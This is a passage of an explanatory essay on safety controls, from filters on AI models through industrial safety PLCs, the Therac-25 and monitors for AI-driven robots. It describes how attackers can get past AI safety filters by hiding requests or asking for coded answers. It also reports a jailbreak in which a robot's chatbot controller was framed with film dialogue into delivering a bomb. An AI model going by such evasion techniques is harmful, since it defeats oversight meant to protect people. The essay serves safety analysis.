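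A filter could also read the model's answers, which would catch a weapons recipe written in plain English even if the request was hidden. But an attacker can ask for a coded answer. Ball and colleagues show that filtering outputs is also intractable in some natural settings, again under cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem is about catching every harmful prompt. A small filter could still stop most attackers, because few of them would build a time-lock puzzle. The theorem also doesn't rule out filters that use as much computation as the model, or that examine the model's internal workings. The accelerator could run such a filter, and the guarantee processor would only have to check that the approved filter ran and that its decision took effect. This takes more computation per request, and people would again have to trust the accelerator's far more complicated hardware.

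Operators could also leave less room for hidden messages. A hospital booking system might accept only a date, a department and a patient number, and the guarantee processor could check that format exactly, but the system would be much less useful than a chatbot. For open conversation, the approvers would need a filter roughly as capable as the model, and Ball and colleagues' result does not guarantee that such a filter would judge well.

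## Safety controllers in factories and process plants

Factories and process plants already rely on small, dependable controllers to stop dangerous machines. These controllers respond to quantities such as pressure, speed and position, and engineers decide beforehand which values are dangerous, so the controllers don't need a filter that can interpret language.

### From a sensor to a closed valve

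An ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs an industrial process by opening valves and starting motors. A safety PLC is usually a separate controller that acts only when something goes wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. The ordinary control system regulates how fast the tank fills, and a fault that opened its valve could make the tank overflow. The safety system therefore has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. A typical design works as follows:

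1. The sensor sends the safety PLC a current of 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. A current of zero therefore indicates a broken wire, not an empty tank.
2. Many times a second, the safety PLC compares the level with a fixed limit.
3. While the level is below the limit, the safety PLC supplies power that holds the shutdown valve open against a spring.
4. If the level reaches the limit, the safety PLC cuts the power and the spring closes the valve.
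5. The valve stays closed until somebody has checked the tank and reset the system.

A power cut or a broken wire to the valve also closes it, so some of the most common faults lead to the safe state even if nothing detects them. The separate sensor matters because if both systems shared one and it stuck at "half full", the ordinary controller would keep filling the tank and the safety PLC would not react.

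A safety PLC runs software, like the guarantee processor, but people keep that software small and rarely change it. The manufacturer supplies the operating software, and an independent body certifies it. The plant's engineers usually write their own part in a language such as ladder logic, which looks like a wiring diagram and omits features that make programs hard to check. For the tank, the essential part of their program is a single comparison. Many safety PLCs run the program on two processors and compare the results. A watchdog timer cuts the outputs if the program takes too long, and brief test pulses check that each output can still switch off. If a self-test finds a dangerous fault, the controller goes to the safe state.

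The safe state isn't always "off". A chip without power stops computing, but a chemical reaction without cooling may get hotter, and a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load if the power fails. Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of industrial controls, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", so engineers have to identify the event before they can choose the response.

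### How often a safety function may fail

The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Several industries, including machinery, nuclear power and chemical processing, have their own standards based on it. A hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and a risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might rupture. The safety function must open a valve within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and it must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

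The standard groups these reliability requirements into safety integrity levels:

| SIL | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

If a hazard would otherwise kill somebody about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. The percentages apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions in frequent use, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures instead.

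A function that acts so rarely can be broken for months before anyone notices. Suppose that the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, and that technicians test it once a year. A failure can happen at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

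PFD ≈ λτ / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between tests. With λ at 10^-6 per hour and τ at 8,760 hours, the result is 0.0044. The function would fail about 0.4% of the time when needed, which is within the range for SIL 2. Put another way, the plant would be without protection for an average of 38 hours a year.

Self-tests lower the PFD by reducing λ. If the equipment had ten dangerous failures per million hours and the self-tests caught nine of them, one per million hours would remain, which is the rate used in this example. More frequent testing by technicians also lowers the PFD, to about 0.04% if they test monthly.

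The plant could also install two complete channels, either of which can close the valve. Both could still fail for the same reason, for instance because a technician set both sensors wrongly or the same residue blocked both pipes. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, a simplified formula from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, gives

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With β at 5%, separate failures of the two channels contribute 0.002% and common causes contribute 0.022%, or about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The total is about 0.024%, which is within the range for SIL 3. If the channels were completely independent, the total would be 0.003%, within the range for SIL 4.

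Two channels cause about twice as many false stops as one, because either can stop the process by mistake. Many plants therefore use three channels and stop the process only when at least two of them signal a stop. At the same failure rates, this arrangement has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.029%, nearly as low as with two channels.

These calculations cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component. The standard also covers systematic failures, including software errors, maintenance mistakes and wrong specifications. A second channel with the same software bug fails in the same circumstances as the first. A low PFD is therefore not enough to earn a SIL. The standard also sets requirements for how companies design, check and manage the system.

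Redundancy also doesn't help if engineers chose the wrong variable to measure. Suppose the real danger is a toxic gas leaking from the pressure vessel. A leak lowers the pressure, so two perfect pressure sensors would read well below 2.6 bar while the gas spread through the building. The PFD would still be 0.024%, because it measures only the chance that the system fails to respond to high pressure.

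### Stopping a machine before a hand reaches it

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine, such as a metal press. If a hand breaks a beam, the safety controller stops the press. The curtain has to be far enough from the moving parts that they stop before the hand reaches them.

The international standard ISO 13855 gives the formula for this distance. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition uses

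S = (K × T) + D + Z

where S is the distance, K is the speed of approach and T is the total time from detection until the machine stops. D allows for how far a hand can reach past the beams before they detect it, and Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error. (The standard writes D as D_DS.) For a hand moving at 2,000 mm a second and a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, K × T is 400 mm. The 2010 edition combined the allowances in one term, as DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) shows in its comparison of the two, but the 400 mm is the same in both.

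The allowances can matter as much as the stopping time. For curtains that detect hands and fingers, Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the allowance from the older edition of the standard as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. When d is 30, this adds 128 mm to the required distance. The current edition appears to keep the rule, since the formula DGUV gives for slightly coarser curtains starts at 208 mm when d is 40, the same value the older formula gives at its upper limit.

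If Z is zero, the total is 528 mm. When the total is above 500 mm, the standard allows it to be recalculated at a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, but the distance can't be less than 500 mm. Here the recalculation gives 448 mm, so the curtain goes 500 mm from the danger.

This result depends on measurements that can become outdated. If the brakes wear and the press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the required distance rises to 608 mm. The curtain would still detect every hand, but it would be more than 100 mm too close. According to Pilz, engineers must use the longest of ten stopping-time measurements, which allows for variation on the day but not for later wear.

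The formula also reflects assumptions about people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3,000 mm a second would cover 600 mm in the 0.2 seconds the press needs to stop. The curtain detects only a broken beam, so the standard's committee had to decide which human movements to plan for.

### Letting a pallet through

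A light curtain on a press stops the machine for a hand, a dropped glove or a cardboard box. This is usually acceptable because none of them needs to pass through. But if a conveyor carries pallets into a robot's work area, the curtain there has to let each pallet through and still stop the robot for a person.

The usual solution is muting, in which the safety controller ignores the curtain for a short time while a pallet passes. Suppose pallets are 1.2 metres long and move at 0.2 metres a second, and two extra sensors stand 0.6 metres apart in front of the curtain. A pallet reaches the second sensor three seconds after the first and then blocks both for a while. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second would get from one to the other in less than half a second and would be too narrow to block both at once. The controller therefore mutes the curtain only if both sensors are blocked, in the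 right order and about three seconds apart. It also limits how long the muting can last, so that a stuck pallet can't leave the opening unprotected indefinitely.

This arrangement distinguishes pallets from people by length and speed. A person pushing a long trolley at the conveyor's pace could produce the same signals as a pallet. Somebody could also ride in on a pallet or squeeze in beside one while the curtain was muted. Engineers can narrow the opening, add sensors at the sides or require pallets of an exact size, but each measure addresses only one way of getting in.

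Letting pallets through changes the rule from "stop if anything enters" to "stop if a person enters", and no single beam can detect whether something is a person. Muting, which temporarily suspends the stop function while a pallet passes, works well when pallets have nearly the same shape and the conveyor moves steadily. With mixed loads, the sensors need to recognise what is passing, which is one reason for using camera-based protection.

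### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, company letters and government records.

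The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. The X-ray mode needed a much stronger beam, because the equipment that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

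The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that guarded against unsafe settings. Its computer only made it more convenient to use. AECL gave the Therac-25's software more responsibility for safety and chose not to duplicate all the older hardware protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, with no justification for the number.

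In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then went back and corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a bug caused the software to miss changes made during most of that time. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the requested 202. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April, the same bug caused an overdose that killed another patient at the hospital within three weeks.

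AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after the March accident. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help and found that it depended on how fast she had edited the entries on the screen.

The Therac-20 had the same software bug that had appeared in Texas. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students started using it. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The protective circuits prevented harm by keeping the beam from coming on, but they also made the software look safer than it was. Leveson and Turner warn that software with a long record of use isn't necessarily safe in a new machine.

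Fixing the Tyler bug would not have been enough, because a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL later added a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of dangerously high radiation. Previously, the software shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

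That circuit needed no information about the patient, because no treatment called for such a strong pulse. But it couldn't detect an ordinary dose going to the wrong person, so a hospital would still need people to check the prescription and the patient's identity.

A safety PLC depends on software too, so the difference between safe and dangerous systems is not simply one of hardware versus software. The Therac-25's software both ran the treatment and provided much of the protection against its own mistakes. One programmer had developed it over several years, apparently with very little documentation. The safety system on the storage tank has a much smaller program and can close its valve even if the ordinary controller fails completely. Not all backups are this independent. In 2017, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up to the original investigation, that software often controlled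 the hardware backups that engineers still used.

### Interpreting danger in advance

"Do not injure anyone" is a semantic rule, but people can translate much of it into measurements before a machine runs. In a hazard analysis, engineers and operators list the ways a machine could hurt someone and trace each to a physical event. They then look for a response that would prevent the injury and a measurement that changes early enough for that response to work.

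| Harm | What people work out beforehand | What the device detects | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vessel ruptures | How much pressure it can withstand | Pressure of 2.6 bar | Open a valve within two seconds |
| A press crushes a hand | How fast hands move and how fast the press stops | A broken light beam | Stop the press |
| A radiation machine burns a patient | The strongest pulse that any treatment needs | A pulse above that level | Shut off the beam |

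The device only has to make the comparison in the third column. Its limit can be cautious, like the stricter rules that a chip can enforce, because an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than an injury. Designers can also change the surroundings to suit the device, for example by fencing a press so that the only way in is through the light curtain.

This approach works because the injuries have physical causes that a sensor can detect in time, and because each machine does a limited number of things. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a vessel will withstand, and that limit is the same whatever the reason for filling it. The approach would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, since there is no similar way to calculate when an answer about bacteria becomes dangerous.

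Even for machines, translating harm into measurements is often where things go wrong. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which sorted them by primary cause:

| Stage at which the cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
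| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

With only 34 incidents, the exact percentages don't mean much, but Leveson and Turner make a similar point about accidents involving computers. They say most of these accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody planned for, and they consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors played a part.

A hazard analysis can also go out of date, as the 20% for later changes shows. If a plant switches to a chemical that reacts faster, the pressure may rise too quickly for a valve that takes two seconds to open. The safety PLC would still carry out its instructions correctly, so somebody has to repeat the analysis whenever the process changes.

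### Language models and safety decisions

AI could take over some of this interpretation while a plant is running. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators false but plausible information.

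The guidance does not reject all AI near machinery, and notes that some modern PLCs already run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting unusual readings or keeping equipment in a known safe state. According to the guidance, language models will probably be used mainly in business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic and some conventional safety systems, but its advice focuses on machine learning, language models and agents.

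Language models have improved since the guidance appeared, which weakens its objection that they make up answers. Other objections depend less on a model's general ability. AI may respond too slowly for a process with strict time limits. Its decisions can be hard to explain to an auditor, and its accuracy can decline when the plant changes. CISA also notes that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards for critical infrastructure.

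Even at the least strict end of SIL 3, a model would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous situations. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a single miss. They might have to repeat the tests after updating the model, and the results would be little evidence of how it would handle an attacker trying to fool it. The tank's single comparison is much easier to check because engineers can examine it directly.

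CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. It also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to the network. These precautions are sensible, but a human supervisor can't replace a fast safety controller. In the light curtain calculation, the whole system has 0.2 seconds to respond, and a person would need longer than that just to read an alarm. Too many alarms can also make people less attentive. CISA lists this as a risk of AI, and the operator's response to Malfunction 54 is an example.

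A language model could be more useful during the hazard analysis, when engineers have weeks to check its suggestions. For example, it might flag that the pressure sensors would miss a toxic leak. But choosing what to measure is also a safety decision. If engineers adopted a model's list of hazards without checking it, the safety PLC could enforce the model's mistake for years. CISA's guidance leaves responsibility for functional safety with humans.

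## Robots whose hazards depend on context

Engineers can list the hazards of a press or a storage tank because each does only a few things. A robot that runs on an AI model can do many things in many places, and the same movement may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of hot water, which a robot can safely pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. In a *Science Robotics* article summarised in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Pappas and others argue that work on aligning AI has concentrated on chatbots, while robots need to judge harm from context.

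### What a robot can measure

A robot pouring hot water from a kettle can turn its joints through the same angles whether the water goes into a mug or onto a hand, and the kettle gets lighter at the same rate, so these measurements may not distinguish the two. Measuring contact force would not help either. Suppose the robot pours 50 grams of water a second from 10 centimetres above the hand. The stream lands at about 1.4 metres a second and exerts 0.07 newtons. If the limit for contact with a hand were 140 newtons, this force would be one two-thousandth of the limit. The heat causes the injury, since a 250-gram mugful at 90°C holds about 58 kilojoules more than the same water at 35°C.

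The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on fitting it into a workplace. Sharif (2026) points out in *Rethinking robotic safety* that the standard is built around robot cells, the enclosed areas where factories have traditionally kept robots. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure with which a robot may touch people who share its workspace. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition absorbed this document and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because the danger depends on the task as well as the arm. An arm pressing with 100 newtons exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres.

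Speed, force and energy are all device-checkable. The energy of a moving part is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so 10 kilograms moving at 1 metre a second carry 5 joules, and halving the speed cuts this to 1.25. Other rules need more than a measurement:

| Rule | What the robot measures | What it has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Move no faster than 0.25 metres a second | Joint speeds | Nothing |
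| Press with no more than 140 newtons | Force or motor torque | Nothing |
| Stop if anything comes within a metre | Distance | Nothing |
| Stop if a person comes within a metre | Distance | People |
| Do not pour hot water on anyone | Temperature, angle of the kettle | Hands, and where the water will land |
| Do not help with an attack | Nothing relevant | Somebody's intentions |

Penn Engineering describes a case in which researchers persuaded a robot's chatbot controller to deliver a bomb by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. A robot can carry a bomb at walking pace and put it down gently without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance.

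Engineers can sometimes remove the need for a machine to recognize a hazard. A drinks machine can pour hot water behind a door, with a switch that stops the flow when someone opens the door. Engineers could prevent a household robot from handling any liquid above 45°C, but then it couldn't make tea.

### A safety system that looks for people

A neural network that recognises people gives answers with some probability of error, whereas safety standards expect predictable behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, describe a prototype that tries to reconcile the two. They divide the hazards of working beside a robot into three levels:

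- **Distance:** a person comes too close.
- **Objects:** something or someone that doesn't belong is in the workspace, such as an unauthorised visitor.
- **Behaviour:** a person moves in a dangerous way, for example by falling or lurching towards the robot.

Only the distance check runs on the prototype's safety hardware. A language model helped to derive its rule from ISO 13849-1, a standard on the safety-related parts of machine controls, and the design calls for engineers to verify the result. The language model plays no part while the robot is working. The rule treats the separation as safe when

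d ≥ v × T + D

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the highest speed at which they could approach each other, and T is the time from capturing an image to reaching a decision. D is a margin for braking, for example 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. The system works as follows:

1. Two identical small computers process camera images independently. Each has its own processor, memory and power supply.
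2. On each computer, a neural network draws a box around every person it finds.
3. Ordinary code converts the boxes into positions in the workspace and calculates the distances.
4. The robot stops if a person is in the nearest zone, slows down if a person is in the next one, and otherwise runs at full speed.
5. The computers exchange regular signals and check each other's voltages. If one fails, the other keeps watching while it restarts.

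The researchers timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes:

| Scene | Average time to a decision | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in clear view | 35.0 milliseconds | 57.7 milliseconds |
| A partly hidden worker | 35.0 milliseconds | 52.6 milliseconds |
| Two or more workers | 39.5 milliseconds | 53.9 milliseconds |

Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 9 centimetres in the longest of these times, so the recognition itself is fast enough to be useful. But 10,000 cycles at the average speed take only about six minutes, and the longest delay measured in that time is not a guaranteed maximum.

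The formula also appears to leave out the person's movement while the robot brakes. T ends when the computer reaches a decision, whereas the time in the light-curtain standard runs until the machine has stopped. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second and a person walking at 1.6 metres a second are heading towards each other, and the robot needs 0.3 metres to brake. The formula requires about 0.6 metres between them. But steady braking over 0.3 metres takes 0.6 seconds, and the person walks almost a metre in that time, so the safe distance is about 1.4 metres. Faster recognition would not correct this error, so somebody would have to notice it when checking the rule.

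Huang's team also caused faults on purpose. The system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. It took two seconds to detect a failed sensor, because the designers chose a long delay to avoid false alarms. A person can walk more than 3 metres in that time, so the design depends on the other computer still detecting them. Restarting a computer after a serious fault took about 40 seconds, during which the system had no backup.

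The published results do not include how often the network overlooked a person. The team tested the detection of abnormal objects and behaviour on a separate workstation, and the results were weak. Their score was the chance that the system rates a random abnormal example as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one set of industrial recordings scored 0.45.

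Huang and colleagues aim for their prototype to reach Performance Level d, the second-highest of five grades in ISO 13849-1, and for no single fault to disable its protection. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, level d means one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. Huang and colleagues don't claim certification. An assessor would need evidence about how often the components fail, how the team developed the software, and how well the network finds people in the places where the robot will work.

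Performance levels mainly concern failures of the control system, but a person the system fails to detect is in the same danger whatever the cause. Engineers would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous miss to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the network causes less than one per million hours. That would take 1,000 robots 125 days of continuous operation.

### Why two copies can make the same mistake

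A second computer protects against a broken chip but much less against a mistake by the model. Huang and colleagues describe only one model for finding people. If both computers run it on similar images, they do the same arithmetic with the same weights. If nearly all the people in the training images were standing or walking, both copies may mistake a worker kneeling behind a crate for part of the crate. The computers would then agree, their voltages would be normal, and the robot would continue at full speed.

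As with two safety channels in a plant, the second copy helps only when it doesn't fail together with the first. If each copy misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million. If the second copy always fails when the first does, both miss one person in 1,000, the same rate as a single copy. In practice the copies may process slightly different frames, so one could catch a borderline case that the other misses.

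Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together, and Sharif, whose company 3Laws sells robot safety software, recommends combining diverse, cheaper ones. A laser scanner would detect something where the worker is kneeling, even if it couldn't identify it. But it would also detect the crate, so designers have to decide what the robot should do when the scanner detects an object and the camera detects no person. Stopping every time would be safe, but it would bring back the unnecessary stops that recognition could have prevented.

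### Standards for learned components

Mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This document, known as TR 5469, is a technical report, which Nemko, a testing and certification company, distinguishes from a standard with mandatory requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted it in India. It suggests grading AI by its role in the system:

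| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system | A network that detects people |
| B | Helps only during development | A language model that drafts a safety rule |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that determines how often the robot passes people |
| D | Is outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A camera that counts finished parts |

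TR 5469 also assigns each piece of AI to a class based on how well engineers can check it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which can include a simple formula whose values engineers set by hand. They cover only part of what Class II needs, but additional methods can cover the rest. Nobody knew a sufficient set of methods for Class III when TR 5469 came out. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

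The scheme doesn't accept Class III technology at levels A to C, so designers can use it only where it can't affect the safety function. The makers of a person detector would therefore have to qualify it as Class II by specifying properties, such as finding people in poor light, and showing how to test each one. They would also have to finish training before the robot started work. At levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, because a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

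ISO and IEC are building on the report with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The series also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from a system containing AI.

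### A simple monitor over a complex controller

In that arrangement, a learned controller does the task, and a simple certified monitor can override it. For a robot arm, it could work like this:

1. The controller proposes the next small movement.
2. The monitor calculates where the arm would end up if it made that movement and then braked as hard as possible.
3. If the arm would stop before reaching any obstacle, the monitor allows the movement.
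4. Otherwise, the monitor brakes the arm immediately.

The monitor works regardless of how the controller selects movements, so developers can replace the controller without certifying the new one to the same standard. The monitor needs its own reliable readings of the arm's position and speed, the weight of its load and the distance to obstacles.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a related design for Hitachi, in which several protective checks surround a learned controller. The controller had learned by trial and error to move a cube with a simulated arm while a person entered the workspace. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check made the arm safer, and all of them combined worked better than any one alone. The checks sometimes stopped the arm when the controller would have finished safely. Fraunhofer considers the lost productivity acceptable,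 but gives no rates for the safety improvement or the unnecessary stops.

A monitor that tracks only the arm and nearby obstacles would allow the robot to pour hot water on a hand, because the arm doesn't hit anything. To prevent the injury, the monitor would have to find the hand, predict where the water will land and measure the water's temperature. It would then contain its own recognition model, and developers would face the same certification problem they had hoped to avoid in the controller.

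It would also need a different response, because braking the arm would leave the kettle tilted and the water flowing. The robot would have to tilt the kettle back, and even if it could do so instantly, about 7 grams of hot water would already be in the air. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for a robot in advance, so that withdrawing its permission to act doesn't create a new hazard.

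### When switching off makes a robot fall

Cutting the power is especially risky for a robot that has to balance. If a 70-kilogram robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. The fall would release nearly 600 joules, more than 100 times the energy of a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre a second.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, initially had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the company later added a safety PLC and a "Category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to rest and then removes power.

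Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, had to work behind barriers. In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Its response depends on what sort of human presence it detects, said Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026).

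A seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall, but sitting down, unlike closing a valve with a spring, requires working motors, a charged battery and software that keeps the robot balanced on the way down. A monitor therefore can't safely cut off a faulty controller unless something else can balance the robot for the next second or two. A robot on a staircase, or one with a person crouching behind it, may also have nowhere safe to sit.

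ISO has proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, because existing standards leave a gap for such machines. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It proposes requirements for all their significant hazards in workplaces closed to the public, including hazards from foreseeable misuse. A separate Part 2 will deal with fitting the robots into particular applications.

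ISO's public summary contains no specific rule on falling or sitting down. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes the aim as defining safe outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Novanta, a supplier involved in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests publication in 2028. The draft excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. Boiling water is not a listed example, but it raises the same problem, so even the finished standard may not address the kettle.

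The EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on January 20, 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) cites a guide according to which none of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots had yet been published. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate a walking humanoid's safety without a harmonised standard that fully defines it.

### How far recognition can narrow the gap

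Certified recognition could achieve more than the kettle example suggests, because a reliable person detector would support many cautious rules at once. A robot could follow the rule "Do not move hot liquids, blades or heavy loads within a metre of a person" without assessing each pour. It would need to recognise people, identify roughly what it was holding and measure distance. Developers could stop the detector from learning further, test it in the building where it will work and back it up with other sensors. The building's owner could improve the lighting and control who comes in.

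This approach fails when the task requires the robot to be close to people. A care robot may have to wash a patient's hands in warm water. A thermometer could enforce a limit of 40°C, but the robot would need other rules for razors and pills, and for helping people out of bed, where a grip that steadies one patient could injure another. With 200 kinds of object and 50 actions, there are 10,000 object-action pairs, and 2 million combinations if a second object also matters. Nobody could do a conventional hazard analysis of each one.

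Alexander Robey, the first author of the *Science Robotics* article, says robots could often rely on predefined shutdown limits in the past because people could anticipate most of the risks. The article recommends giving AI models explicit written rules, putting safety checks at several stages of the system, and training models on data about safety. These measures are more flexible than a list of limits, but they rely partly on the model's judgment of context, and none comes with a failure rate to compare with Performance Level d.

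Experience could supply some of the missing evidence, but robots have little of it so far. Agility's have logged more than 65,000 hours, about 2% of the 3 million in the testing example, and earlier models worked behind barriers. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that rare and ambiguous situations determine whether a robot is safe, and that a home full of children, pets and clutter produces many of them. He thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from such cases. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is reasonable, since makers of self-driving cars have spent more than ten years and billions of dollars collecting unusual cases. Research on standards is also limited. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering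 for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and gave less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

Certified recognition therefore looks easiest to achieve for robots that do a few tasks in workplaces their owners control. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says the path to the home is through industry. Warehouse work should make robots better at detecting people, but it will give them little experience with razors, pills or patients.
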